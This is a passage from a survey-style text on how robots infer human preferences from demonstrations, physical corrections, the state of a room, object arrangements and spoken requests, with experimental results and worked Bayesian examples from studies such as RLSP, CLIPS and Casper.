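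The tests used sets of 100 small random mazes with three goals of different value. A version of the algorithm that skipped the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full algorithm caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations, so its cautious start was longer than necessary. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because an expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the expert has no preference among the other squares.

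In another experiment, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations in a set of ten randomly generated environments, then tested what each method had learned in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the reward lost in the worst of these, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some alike, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively after an initial cycle | 2.9 | 13.6 |
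| IRL, cycling through the environments | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Imitation designed to cope with varied environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

The third and fourth rows contradict the usual argument for IRL. A reward function learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator's actions. The advantage of inferring a reward therefore depends heavily on which environments the demonstrations come from. Choosing environments carefully helped most when some were alike and others very different, and helped little when all were about equally different.

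These were tiny simulated worlds, with at most 49 positions in the mazes. The simulated demonstrators followed the noisily rational model exactly, with a β that the algorithm knew. A household robot also can't rebuild the living room at will, though it could ask somebody to move the laptop and demonstrate again. And if the lamp stands beside the long route in every available room, choosing among those rooms won't separate the lamp's effect on the person's route from the laptop's.

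### Learning from a push

People also teach robots by physically moving them. If a robot arm is about to carry coffee over a laptop, the natural response is to push the arm aside. Most robots that work near people treat such a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its original path, so the person has to keep pushing.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong. When the robot feels a push, it does the following:

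1. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and assumes that the person would prefer the bent path.
2. It adds up each feature along both paths.
3. It changes the weights: new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path).
4. It plans the rest of the task again with the new weights.

The number α sets how much the robot learns from one push. In the laptop example, the planned path passes over the laptop once and the bent path doesn't, so the difference in passes is −1. With α at 3 and the weight on length held fixed, one push changes the laptop's weight from 0 to −3. The short route now scores −7 and the long one −6, so the robot goes around without another push. With α at 1, the person has to push three times.

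Because step 4 changes the whole plan, what the robot learns also applies to obstacles the arm hasn't reached yet. In a simulated version of the laptop task, the robot learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections. A comparison method that bent the path without learning any weights needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

Losey and colleagues then asked ten people to correct a real robot arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or taking it over a laptop. When the arm learned from the corrections, people pushed for less time and with less force, and it came closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for an arm that yielded to pushes without learning from them. They didn't find the learning arm any more predictable. The researchers had told participants which behaviour to aim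 for, so the study measured how well people can convey a goal by pushing, not whether the robot can discover their own preferences.

A push can also change something the person didn't mean to correct. Someone who presses the arm down towards the table may tilt the cup by accident, and under the rule above the robot will then learn to tilt cups. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues update only the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this reduced the average number of time steps that needed correcting from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with 12 people, the robot learned in the wrong direction less often. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, its final weights were also better. But when only the height was wrong, it learned the height less accurately than with the original rule, and people used no less time or force to correct it.

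Both rules treat every push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) identifies this as a common limitation of such methods and proposes learning from the whole sequence. For example, a person might move the cup away from the laptop with one push and level it with the next, and the robot has to consider both pushes together to infer what they want.

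### Reading any choice as evidence

In both the laptop demonstration and the push, the person chose one option when others were available, and the robot infers which reward function would make that choice sensible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) turned this into a general recipe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. A builder has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. The noisily rational model then gives the likelihood of each choice, using the reward of the behaviour it stands for. The table shows how the recipe applies to several kinds of human behaviour.

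| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | The routes themselves |
| Picks the better of two routes | Pick the other one | The routes themselves |
| Pushes the arm | Push it in any other way | The planned path, bent to fit each push |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping where it is, or finishing its plan |
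| Praises or scolds the robot | Do the opposite | What the robot did, or what the person had expected of it |
| Gives an instruction | Give a different one | All the behaviours that fit the words |

Even a room nobody is in fits the recipe, since somebody chose to leave it that way.

Switching a robot off can reveal a lot about what matters to a person. Suppose the robot has 2 metres to go, with the laptop directly ahead, when the person presses the switch. Not getting the coffee carries a penalty of 5. The robot considers it equally likely that the penalty for passing over the laptop is 0 or 4.2. If the laptop penalty is 0, letting the robot finish carries a total penalty of 2, and the person would switch it off with a probability of only 0.05. If the laptop penalty is 4.2, the total is 6.2 and the probability is 0.77. By Bayes' rule, the switch-off raises the probability of the higher laptop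 penalty from 50% to 94%.

A robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind to ask for, demonstrations were the most informative at the start. Comparisons between two routes became more useful later, for refining its estimate.

The weak point of the recipe is the list of options, which the robot usually has to guess. Suppose a chair had blocked the short route on nine of the ten days, and on the tenth the demonstrator carried the cup over the laptop. The demonstrator had a real choice only once, and showed no concern for the laptop. A robot that didn't notice the chair would still see nine detours in ten and calculate a penalty of 4.2. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have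 written by hand.

### Asking about the feature the demonstrations left unclear

Suppose the demonstrator had gone around the laptop only half the time. With β at 1, the formula gives a penalty of 2, which exactly offsets the longer route. But the same behavior could come from someone who mildly dislikes having coffee near laptops, or from someone who cares a great deal but forgot about the laptop on half the trips while concentrating on keeping the cup level.

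Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the difference by giving every feature its own β, which represents how consistently the demonstrator attended to it. The model multiplies each feature's weight by its β, so a low weight and a low β look the same in the data. The robot therefore has to ask. Its method, introduced in May 2026, works like this:

1. A language model removes features that people wouldn't consider important for the task, such as the distance to a fork.
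2. For each remaining feature, the robot measures how much the demonstrations vary. People who are attending to a feature tend to keep it steady.
3. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to the feature, and works out which set of features the person most probably neglected.
4. It names them, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind.
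5. It relearns the weights from all the demonstrations. For the named feature it trusts the new ones more, and for the other features it trusts the old ones more.

So the robot is the one that gives the explanation, and the person answers by demonstrating.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more on the features the robot asked about. The robot generally recovered the reward better when it asked about the features the method had identified than when it asked about random ones. The benefit varied with the neglected feature. When the demonstrations neglected height above the table, the robot already did well before asking, because attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights too.

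Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks. In one condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first carried the cup along the path its current learned reward rated highest, so that the person could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best.

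| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, but the gain was only about 2% of the scale. Adding demonstrations without this guidance made the reward slightly worse. People who had watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem.

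Most of the benefit came from step 5, which trusts some demonstrations more than others. When the researchers trusted all demonstrations equally, naming the feature produced a change of −0.017, about the same as the other conditions. When they applied the unequal trust to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature still justifies the unequal trust, because otherwise the robot has no reason to think the person was attending to the laptop. A builder who adds the question but leaves the learning algorithm unchanged should therefore expect little improvement.

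The researchers chose the feature that the robot named in this study, so it was always the right one, and only the simulations test whether the method can find the feature by itself. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path.

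The researchers had also told participants at the start that all four features mattered. Nobody was indifferent to the laptop, so the study couldn't test whether the robot can distinguish people who don't care about a feature from people who care but neglected it in their demonstrations. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version should first ask whether the feature matters at all, so that people who don't care about it wouldn't have to give extra demonstrations. Whether the question is worth the interruption depends on how serious a mistake would be.

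## Reading preferences from the state of a room

A room that people already live in contains some of the same information as demonstrations, corrections and answers to questions, but looking at it takes up nobody's time. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been acting in a place long before a robot arrives, so it is already arranged partly to suit them.

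The state of a room can reveal preferences that people forget to mention. Someone who sends a robot to the far door rarely adds that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. A robot that follows only the stated reward will drive through the vase if that is the shortest route. But the intact vase is evidence that the people who live there mind breaking it, because a vase in a busy spot would probably be broken by now if they didn't.

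### What a robot can learn from an intact vase

Take a room with two equally short routes across it, one of which goes through a vase. A careful person always takes the clear route. An indifferent person picks at random, so the vase survives each crossing with a probability of 0.5. The robot starts from even odds and finds the vase intact. If the person has crossed the room once, Bayes' rule gives

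P(careful | intact) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

The probability that an indifferent person would leave the vase intact after five crossings is only 0.5⁵, or 0.03, so the probability of "careful" rises to 0.97. A robot that doesn't know how often the person has crossed has to average over the possible numbers of crossings. If one crossing and five are equally likely, the probability of "careful" is 0.79.

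The layout matters as much as the number of crossings. If the route through the vase is two steps longer than the clear one, the noisily rational model with β at 1 predicts that an indifferent person takes the longer route on only 12% of crossings, so after five crossings the probability of "careful" is only 0.65. If the route through the vase is two steps shorter, a single crossing raises the probability to 0.89. If no sensible route passes the vase, an indifferent person avoids it as reliably as a careful one. The probability then stays at 0.5 however many times the person crosses the room, unless the robot also considers who put the vase out of the way and why.

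### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

The calculation above compares two kinds of people and one kind of history. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the algorithm that Shah and colleagues introduced, extends it to any reward that is a weighted sum of features. It adapts maximum-entropy IRL to a case where the robot sees no demonstration, only the state in which one ended. The quantity it tries to maximise is

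P(present state | reward) = the sum of P(history | reward) over all histories that end in the present state

The robot needs a list of features, a model of how actions change the world, and a figure for T, the number of time steps for which the person has been acting. It then does the following:

1. It guesses a weight for each feature.
2. It works out how a noisily rational person with that reward would act in every situation.
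3. It considers every history of T steps that ends in the present state, and calculates how probable each one is, given that state and the current reward.
4. It treats each history as a demonstration and works out how maximum-entropy IRL would change the weights to fit it.
5. It averages these changes, counting probable histories more heavily, adjusts the weights and returns to step 2.

In the vase room, the robot might start with a weight of 0 on broken vases. The model then predicts that the person will often break the vase, but no history that ends with an intact vase includes a breakage. The weight therefore becomes negative and falls further with each round. As in the laptop example, a prior keeps the penalty from growing without limit.

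Dynamic programming, a standard technique, lets the robot add up the histories without going through them one by one. It still requires a complete list of the world's possible states, which is feasible only for very small worlds.

RLSP produces one best-fitting reward instead of a probability for each possible reward. Shah and colleagues (2019) also built a version that estimates the whole posterior, but it was slower and noisier, and they didn't test it further. More testing would be useful for household robots, because a robot with a posterior could identify which features it was unsure about and ask about them.

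Finally, the robot has to combine what it has inferred with what somebody has told it to do:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × stated reward

The number λ sets how much the instruction counts. The inferred reward and the instructed one tend to conflict, because the inferred reward mostly favours leaving the room as it is, while people usually instruct a robot because they want something changed. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they tested, which would be impossible in a home, where the true reward is unknown.

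### Five small test worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three simpler approaches in gridworlds, which are flat simulated worlds made of squares. In each test, a simulated person, Alice, acts first. The robot then sees the result and receives an instruction that usually leaves out something Alice cares about. The first simpler approach only follows the instruction. The second adds a penalty for any change from the features the robot first saw. The third, relative reachability, adds a penalty for making other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs this penalty because no sequence of actions can restore it.

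| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for changes | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Also avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Go on collecting apples, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
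| Do the same when the instruction omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train moves round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with a penalty for changes breaks it immediately, because a broken train's position stops changing. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, because it doesn't help explain how the room came to look as it does.

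In the apple test, the basket was empty when Alice started and now contains two apples. RLSP infers that apples belong in baskets and continues harvesting, while the two penalties can only discourage action. In the battery test, Alice started with two batteries, one is now gone, and the train is running. Both penalties discourage using up a battery because it is irreversible, but RLSP infers that Alice did it on purpose.

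RLSP can't determine the purpose, though. A wish to keep the train running and a wish to get rid of batteries explain the scene almost equally well, so RLSP infers some of each. Both wishes lead the robot to put the battery in the train here, but in a house with a drawer full of spares, a robot that had learned to dislike batteries might empty the drawer.

In the distant vase case, no sensible route for Alice passes the vase, so RLSP correctly infers almost nothing from the vase's survival and then breaks it on the way to the door. The penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did. A cautious builder could combine the two approaches by penalising irreversible changes only to features about which the room provides no evidence.

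In all these tests, the robot knew how the world had looked when Alice started. Shah and colleagues then repeated them with the robot treating every starting state as equally likely. RLSP inferred a smaller penalty for broken vases, since Alice had no chance to break one in many of the possible histories, but the robot still behaved well. In the first vase room, RLSP also stopped inferring a spurious preference for carpets. It had inferred one earlier because Alice mostly crossed carpets in the few histories that fitted the known starting state.

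More surprisingly, the robot now avoided the distant vase. Its inference allowed for the possibility that Alice had started at the purple door, from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase, although she had actually started elsewhere. Shah and colleagues describe the improvement as less overfitting, which is fair for the carpets. But the robot avoided the distant vase because of journeys that Alice never made, and in another layout such journeys could just as easily mislead it.

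### How long the person has been acting

RLSP also has to assume a value for T. If T is too small, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could serve many different goals.

Setting T too large does little harm to inferences about what to avoid. If the robot overestimates how long the vase has survived, it becomes more confident that Alice is careful. The same error does much more harm to inferences about what to do. Suppose a keen apple picker takes an apple at half of all opportunities and a lukewarm one at 1 in 20. If Alice has two apples after 4 opportunities, the probability of that result is 0.375 for a keen picker and 0.014 for a lukewarm one, so a robot that started with even odds becomes 97% confident that she is keen. If the robot believes she has had 40 opportunities, the same two apples make it practically certain that she is lukewarm.

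In the tests, when RLSP assumed too long a past, it still inferred what the robot should avoid but did worse at collecting apples and at the battery task. If it assumes Alice has been acting for 100 steps, the only history that fits is one in which she waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and hardly any reward would explain such a delay. At worst, performance fell to about the level of following the instruction alone.

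Overestimating how long someone has lived in a place could do more damage in a real home. Someone who moved in yesterday may have boxes stacked in the hall, and a robot that assumes they have lived there for a year would conclude that they like having them there.

### Simulating the past backwards

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, removed the need to list every state. Their version, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to guess which action somebody has just taken and another to guess how the world looked before that action. By using them in turn, the algorithm can run the world backwards from the present, like a film in reverse. Each update then takes three steps:

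1. Simulate backwards from the present state and add up the features along the way.
2. From the point this simulation reaches, simulate forwards a person who has the current reward, and add up the features again.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward simulation, and lower the weights of those that are more common in the forward one.

If the algorithm currently assumes that the user wants the vase broken, its forward simulation breaks the vase, but its backward simulation can't, because it starts from an intact vase. The algorithm therefore lowers the weight on broken vases. It simulates one step of the past at first and later extends this to ten.

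Deep RLSP also learns its own features before it learns any reward. It trains a network to encode each state as 30 numbers and reconstruct the state from them. A single observed state contains too little information to learn both features and reward at once, and trying to do so could produce a useless reward that favours only that exact state.

Deep RLSP with handwritten features behaved like the original in the gridworlds. The harder tests used simulated bodies, including a pole that the agent had to keep upright and a two-legged "cheetah". Lindner and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, took snapshots of it in action and gave Deep RLSP only the snapshots. They also tested a much cruder method, which rewards states with features like those in the snapshot, without simulating the past. The table gives the scores from a single snapshot; higher is better.

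| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Matching the snapshot's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

Deep RLSP learned something in every task, but the crude method did better at running and ran backwards almost as well as the original agent. The score of 303 for balancing the pole is an average over three attempts, and the reported error implies that nearly all of it came from one attempt. An established imitation method, which also received the action that followed each snapshot, balanced the pole perfectly but mostly failed at running.

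The best evidence that simulating the past helps came from less obvious skills. From one snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. The crude method learned nothing that looked like balancing.

These results are weaker evidence about rooms than they may seem. Each snapshot included the speed of every joint, so it contained information about movement, whereas a robot looking at a stationary chair in a kitchen gets only the chair's position. The snapshots also came from trained software agents, which are more consistent than people.

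Deep RLSP still needed an accurate simulator, because the reward it inferred using a learned simulator didn't carry over to the real environment. It also assumed a single user, although most homes have several. When Lindner and colleagues extended the simulated past to 30 steps, the results got worse, probably because small errors in the backward simulation accumulated. That is a problem in homes, where habits develop over months. The researchers also acknowledge that a room may be messy only because its owner is too busy to clean it, in which case its state is a poor guide to how clean the owner wants it.

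Direct successors seem scarce. Among work from 2025 and 2026, *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) comes fairly close, since it also infers unstated preferences. Given a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple", its agent uses the present surroundings to work out which preference matters, but it learns the preference itself by watching someone act in a few earlier demonstrations. Psychologists and builders of tidying robots have done more work on inference from physical traces and the arrangement of objects.

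### How people reason from traces

People easily reconstruct the past from physical traces. In Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, participants saw plans of small rooms with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners and a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. They judged which door someone had come through and which goal that person was heading for.

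The researchers' model extends inverse planning by one step. It works out which paths a person with each goal would probably take, and then how likely each path is to leave the crumbs where they are:

P(crumbs | door, goal) = the sum over paths of P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The model assumes that a person is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along the path. Suppose the crumbs are on a square that lies on both the only direct route to a desk, which is 5 squares long, and the only direct route to a window, which is 10 squares long. The probability of dropping crumbs on that square is 1/5 if the person was going to the desk and 1/10 if they were going to the window. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person was going to the desk is 0.67.

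The model's answers correlated with people's at .94 across 23 rooms and 40 participants. For goals alone, the correlation was .95, compared with .49 for a statistical model that used only the number of doors and the crumbs' distance from the doors and corners. In a second version of the experiment, 160 participants also learned which doors or goals the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. They combined this history with the evidence from the crumbs approximately according to Bayes' rule (correlation .91).

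Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings closely matched the first group's judgments, which supports the idea that people answer such questions by reconstructing what happened. The model fitted less well when participants had to judge from two piles of crumbs whether one person or two had been there (correlation .76, confidence interval .43 to .91). A robot in a shared home often faces this question, and these results suggest it is harder than working out where one person was going.

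As with the alien animations, these correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, not accuracy. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also told participants that somebody had been there and had gone straight to one of the corners. A robot would have to establish both facts itself.

*Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024), a review of this research, divides the problem into detecting that a person was involved, reconstructing what they did and explaining why. Even infants associate order with a person's involvement. But people stop making that inference when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order, and they quickly notice small errors of the kind human hands make. The same distinction would help a robot treat a row of books sorted by colour as evidence of a preference, but give little weight to coins lying at the bottom of a bowl, since gravity would have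 pulled them there anyway.

It matters how a room came to be in its current state, because people may not have wanted the traces they left. A robot that treated every visible feature as a preference would see a dresser with some drawers open and conclude that the person likes open drawers. Young children shown a picture of such a dresser can infer whether the person was searching or playing, and how well the person knew where to look.

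People sometimes leave objects in a room to tell others something. Someone who leaves a small object on a chair to show that the seat is taken expects other people to understand why it is there. Like an action that an adult performs for an infant, the object is meant to communicate, so it is different evidence from something left behind by accident. A robot that tidies it away also removes the sign that the seat is taken.

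### Tidying to match existing arrangements

Tidying robots use a more limited form of the idea. They look for a pattern in where somebody has put things and extend it to new objects, without simulating how the room came to look as it does.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) gave a mobile robot a few examples of where a person keeps things. Its prompts show these to a large language model as lines of code, such as one that puts dried figs in a plastic box and another that puts cornmeal on the top rack. The model summarizes the examples as a short general rule and uses it to place objects it has no example for. On a benchmark of such objects, this was right 91.2% of the time. Accuracy was 78.5% when the model had the examples but wasn't asked to summarize them, and 45.6% when it relied on common sense alone. The gap between the last two figures roughly measures how much the person's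 own habits matter. In eight real-world scenarios, the robot put away 85% of the objects.

People follow their own rules less consistently than that benchmark implies. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 online workers to arrange six sets of objects each in a simulated fridge, pantry, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. The fridge arrangements varied more than arrangements based on two sets of handwritten rules like those used to test TidyBot. They differed more from person to person and also from one occasion to the next, as with one participant who kept moving the peanut butter.

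Their benchmark, PARSEC, removes some of the objects from one of a person's arrangements. A system must put them back, using what is still in place and the person's other five arrangements. Their own system, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to write rules for each past arrangement and merge them into one list that allows an object several acceptable places. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) later tested the APOLLO system on the same benchmark. APOLLO trains a small model for each person and uses a language model only when the two most likely places have similar probabilities. The table shows how often each system chose the same surface as the person. APOLLO's small model was trained on that person's past arrangements of the same furniture, while ConSOR was trained only on other types of furniture.

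| System | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | Past arrangements and the present one | 0.61 |
| ContextSortLM | Past arrangements and the present one | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | Past arrangements and the present one | 0.53 |
| TidyBot, given one past arrangement at random | One past arrangement | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | The present arrangement | 0.31 |

ConSOR, which uses only the present arrangement, as RLSP would have to, gives the worst result in the table. This is partly because it is also the only system there that uses neither a language model nor training on the particular person. Even so, the comparison suggests that a robot should remember how a room looked on other days. APOLLO's lead over ContextSortLM is small, and some of it may come from how Collin and Ayub picked the threshold for consulting the language model, which was by trying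 several on existing predictions. APOLLO's clearer advantage is that it consulted the language model about only 23% of the objects. The language-model results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models would probably score higher.

An accuracy of about 0.6 also understates how acceptable the results are, because a person may be happy with an object in several places. Ramachandruni and Chernova showed 108 raters a person's past arrangements and asked which systems' results matched that person's preferences perfectly. Depending on the type of furniture, 38% to 61% said ContextSortLM's results did. Raters accepted most variations but objected to irrelevant items in places that people use often or reserve for a particular purpose, such as a vegetable drawer.

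Most of these systems treat every object as belonging somewhere in the furniture in front of them, and whatever is already there as correctly placed. Ramachandruni and Chernova note that a mug left in the fridge can distort the rules ContextSortLM generates. Collin and Ayub therefore built a second benchmark with whole rooms, where some objects should be left unplaced. APOLLO chose the right surface for 25% of the objects that belonged somewhere and correctly left 47% of the others unplaced. ContextSortLM, using a newer language model than before, scored 30% and 22%.

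Collin and Ayub also moved one in five of the objects already in the room to the wrong place. This lowered accuracy by no more than 0.014, but accuracy was already low, so it didn't have far to fall. A language model had invented all 30 users, each with a fixed style such as keeping everything within easy reach, and they caution that nobody has checked these preferences against those of real people.

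A robot that puts everything in the right place still may not know why it belongs there. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons behind people's arrangements: practicality, personal habit, keeping similar things together, and common sense. Mugs could be beside a kettle because their owner makes tea there or because the owner keeps everything to do with drinks together, and the arrangement would look the same either way. If the kettle moves to the office, an owner with the first reason would probably want some mugs to go with it, while one with the second might prefer them to stay with the glasses.

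## Interpreting incomplete requests with language and vision models

An owner who wants some mugs moved with the kettle can tell the robot, which is quicker than hoping it works out why they were arranged that way. But people leave a lot out when they speak. Someone who asks "Could you bring the mugs?" doesn't say how many, which ones or where to, because they expect the listener to infer the rest from the situation.

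Models pretrained on large collections of text and images can fill gaps in a request in two ways. In an explicit inference, the model supplies a particular number, such as how likely a sentence is, and Bayes' rule combines it with the other evidence. Alternatively, the model can guess the intention directly from the scene and the request. Explicit inference produces probabilities that a builder can trace back to their causes, but someone has to write down the possible goals and the rules of the world in advance. A direct guess needs far less preparation, but its errors are harder to detect.

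### A language model as one part of the inference

CLIPS, short for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, is the method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed in 2024 to add speech to inverse planning. Ordinary inverse planning assumes that a person plans only her own actions. CLIPS assumes that she plans for both herself and the robot, carries out her own part, and mentions a few of the planned steps aloud. Her words are then evidence about the plan, just as a step towards the fridge is. The method works like this:

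1. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan, using the noisily rational model for both parties' actions.
2. It looks a few steps ahead in each plan, picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and forms short commands from them.
3. A language model scores how likely the person's actual words are as a way of expressing each command. Its prompt contains examples of commands in a simple code, each paired with an ordinary English sentence.
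4. The method multiplies each goal's probability by the score for the words and by the probability of the person's own actions, then rescales the results.
5. The robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals according to their probabilities.

In one test problem, set in a simulated household, a person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but the plates imply that the person wants three of each.

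A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose the table is equally likely to be for two, three or four people. The probability that someone puts out a third plate is 0.12 if she needs only two and does it by mistake, and 0.88 if she needs three or four. When she speaks, she names two kinds of item that are still missing. At a table for two or three, those can only be forks and knives. At a table for four, a plate is also missing, so "forks and knives" is one of three possible pairs and has a probability of 1/3.

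| Evidence used | Table for two | Table for three | Table for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plates | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The words | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The robot needs both the plates and the words to infer a table for three, because the plates make a table for two unlikely and the words make a table for four unlikely. It can start fetching forks before it is sure, since all of these goals require at least two. CLIPS did something similar in a gridworld problem where the person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two. It chose the door that led to both of the gems she might have wanted. In another problem, she asked for one red key when her route required two, and CLIPS fetched both.

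CLIPS updates its probabilities only on the person's words and actions. The joint plan also predicts what the robot should do, but the person doesn't choose the robot's actions, so they aren't evidence of her goal. Suppose the robot has stood still for two steps because it is uncertain. Under the joint plan, it would stand still with a probability of 0.12 per step if she needed its help and 0.88 if she didn't. Counting those two steps as evidence would raise the odds that she needs no help to more than 50 to 1, and the robot would go on standing still.

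Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems, in which the goal was one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a household simulator with 6 to 12 possible tasks. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Gridworld | Household simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.37 |
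| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the gridworld, inferring the goal from actions alone worked little better than guessing randomly among four gems. The researchers varied how much the words and the actions revealed, so the size of these gaps depends on which problems they chose. A score of 1 was impossible because some problems fit several goals equally well. The 100 people who judged the gridworld problems averaged 0.67, and CLIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with their judgments.

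Better inference also led to better help. In the gridworld, reaching the goal took 26% more steps when the robot used words alone and 68% more when it used actions alone. In the household simulator, 87% of the help CLIPS chose was correct, compared with 64% for a system that followed the words literally. The tests somewhat favored CLIPS, because the simulated person followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes, at least until the robot clearly deviated from it.

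CLIPS is hard to use in a home, mainly because it needs a formal description of every object and action in advance. Like exact inverse planning, it also becomes impractical when there are many goals, and it can't ask a question when it is unsure.

### Guessing the intention directly

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CASPER*, gave most of this work to a vision-language model. Casper helps someone who is steering a robot from a distance. Suppose the user moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot, and the jar is closer to the laptop. A method that goes by distance would choose the laptop, although hardly anyone wants to pour pasta onto one. Casper avoids this mistake as follows:

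1. A VLM looks at the camera image and lists what the user could plausibly want next. Each option combines one of the robot's eight skills with an object, such as "pick up the apple". The list leaves out putting something down when the gripper is empty.
2. A second VLM receives a series of recent images and picks one option. Labels mark the objects, a mask highlights the gripper, and an arrow shows which way the gripper has been moving.
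3. The system runs the second step several times in parallel. If too few of the answers agree, it stays silent and tries again with newer images.
4. If enough agree, the robot announces what it proposes to do. The user accepts or refuses with a key. After an acceptance, the robot carries out the skill and hands back control.

All of the inference runs in the background while the user keeps steering.

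Thirteen able-bodied people tried Casper on a two-armed mobile robot. The three tasks had two to five steps each and included fetching pasta from a shelf and pouring it into a container. The participants also steered the robot manually and used two older kinds of assistance.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 219 seconds |
| Manual control | 76.4% | 256 seconds |
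| Bayesian inference from the gripper's distance to each object | 45.0% | 253 seconds |
| Assuming that the nearest object is the target | 40.3% | 248 seconds |

Both older methods did much worse than no assistance. The 88.9% doesn't measure how accurately Casper inferred intentions, because users could refuse a wrong guess and the robot sometimes failed at a task it had inferred correctly.

The comparison also doesn't show that guessing directly is better than Bayesian inference. The Bayesian method had no information about which actions made sense, and the older methods' errors included trying to pick up the table. Casper made their job easier by choosing the skill for them, but a fairer comparison would also have given the Bayesian method a sensible prior over the objects. In the pasta example, suppose a VLM rates the pot as 99 times as likely as the laptop, and each movement of the jar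 favours the laptop by 7.4 to 1, like a step in the kitchen calculation. After two movements, the laptop's probability is still only 0.36. After three, it is 0.80, so this prior is too weak or β is too high, and the builder can see which numbers to adjust. The robot arm of Fu and colleagues already works in roughly this way, as a language model proposes goals and joystick movements reweight them.

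Casper can recognise many combinations of skill and object, but it cannot represent finer details of the user's intention, such as wanting the robot to pour slowly or pass behind a chair.

### Using dialogue, tone and background sounds

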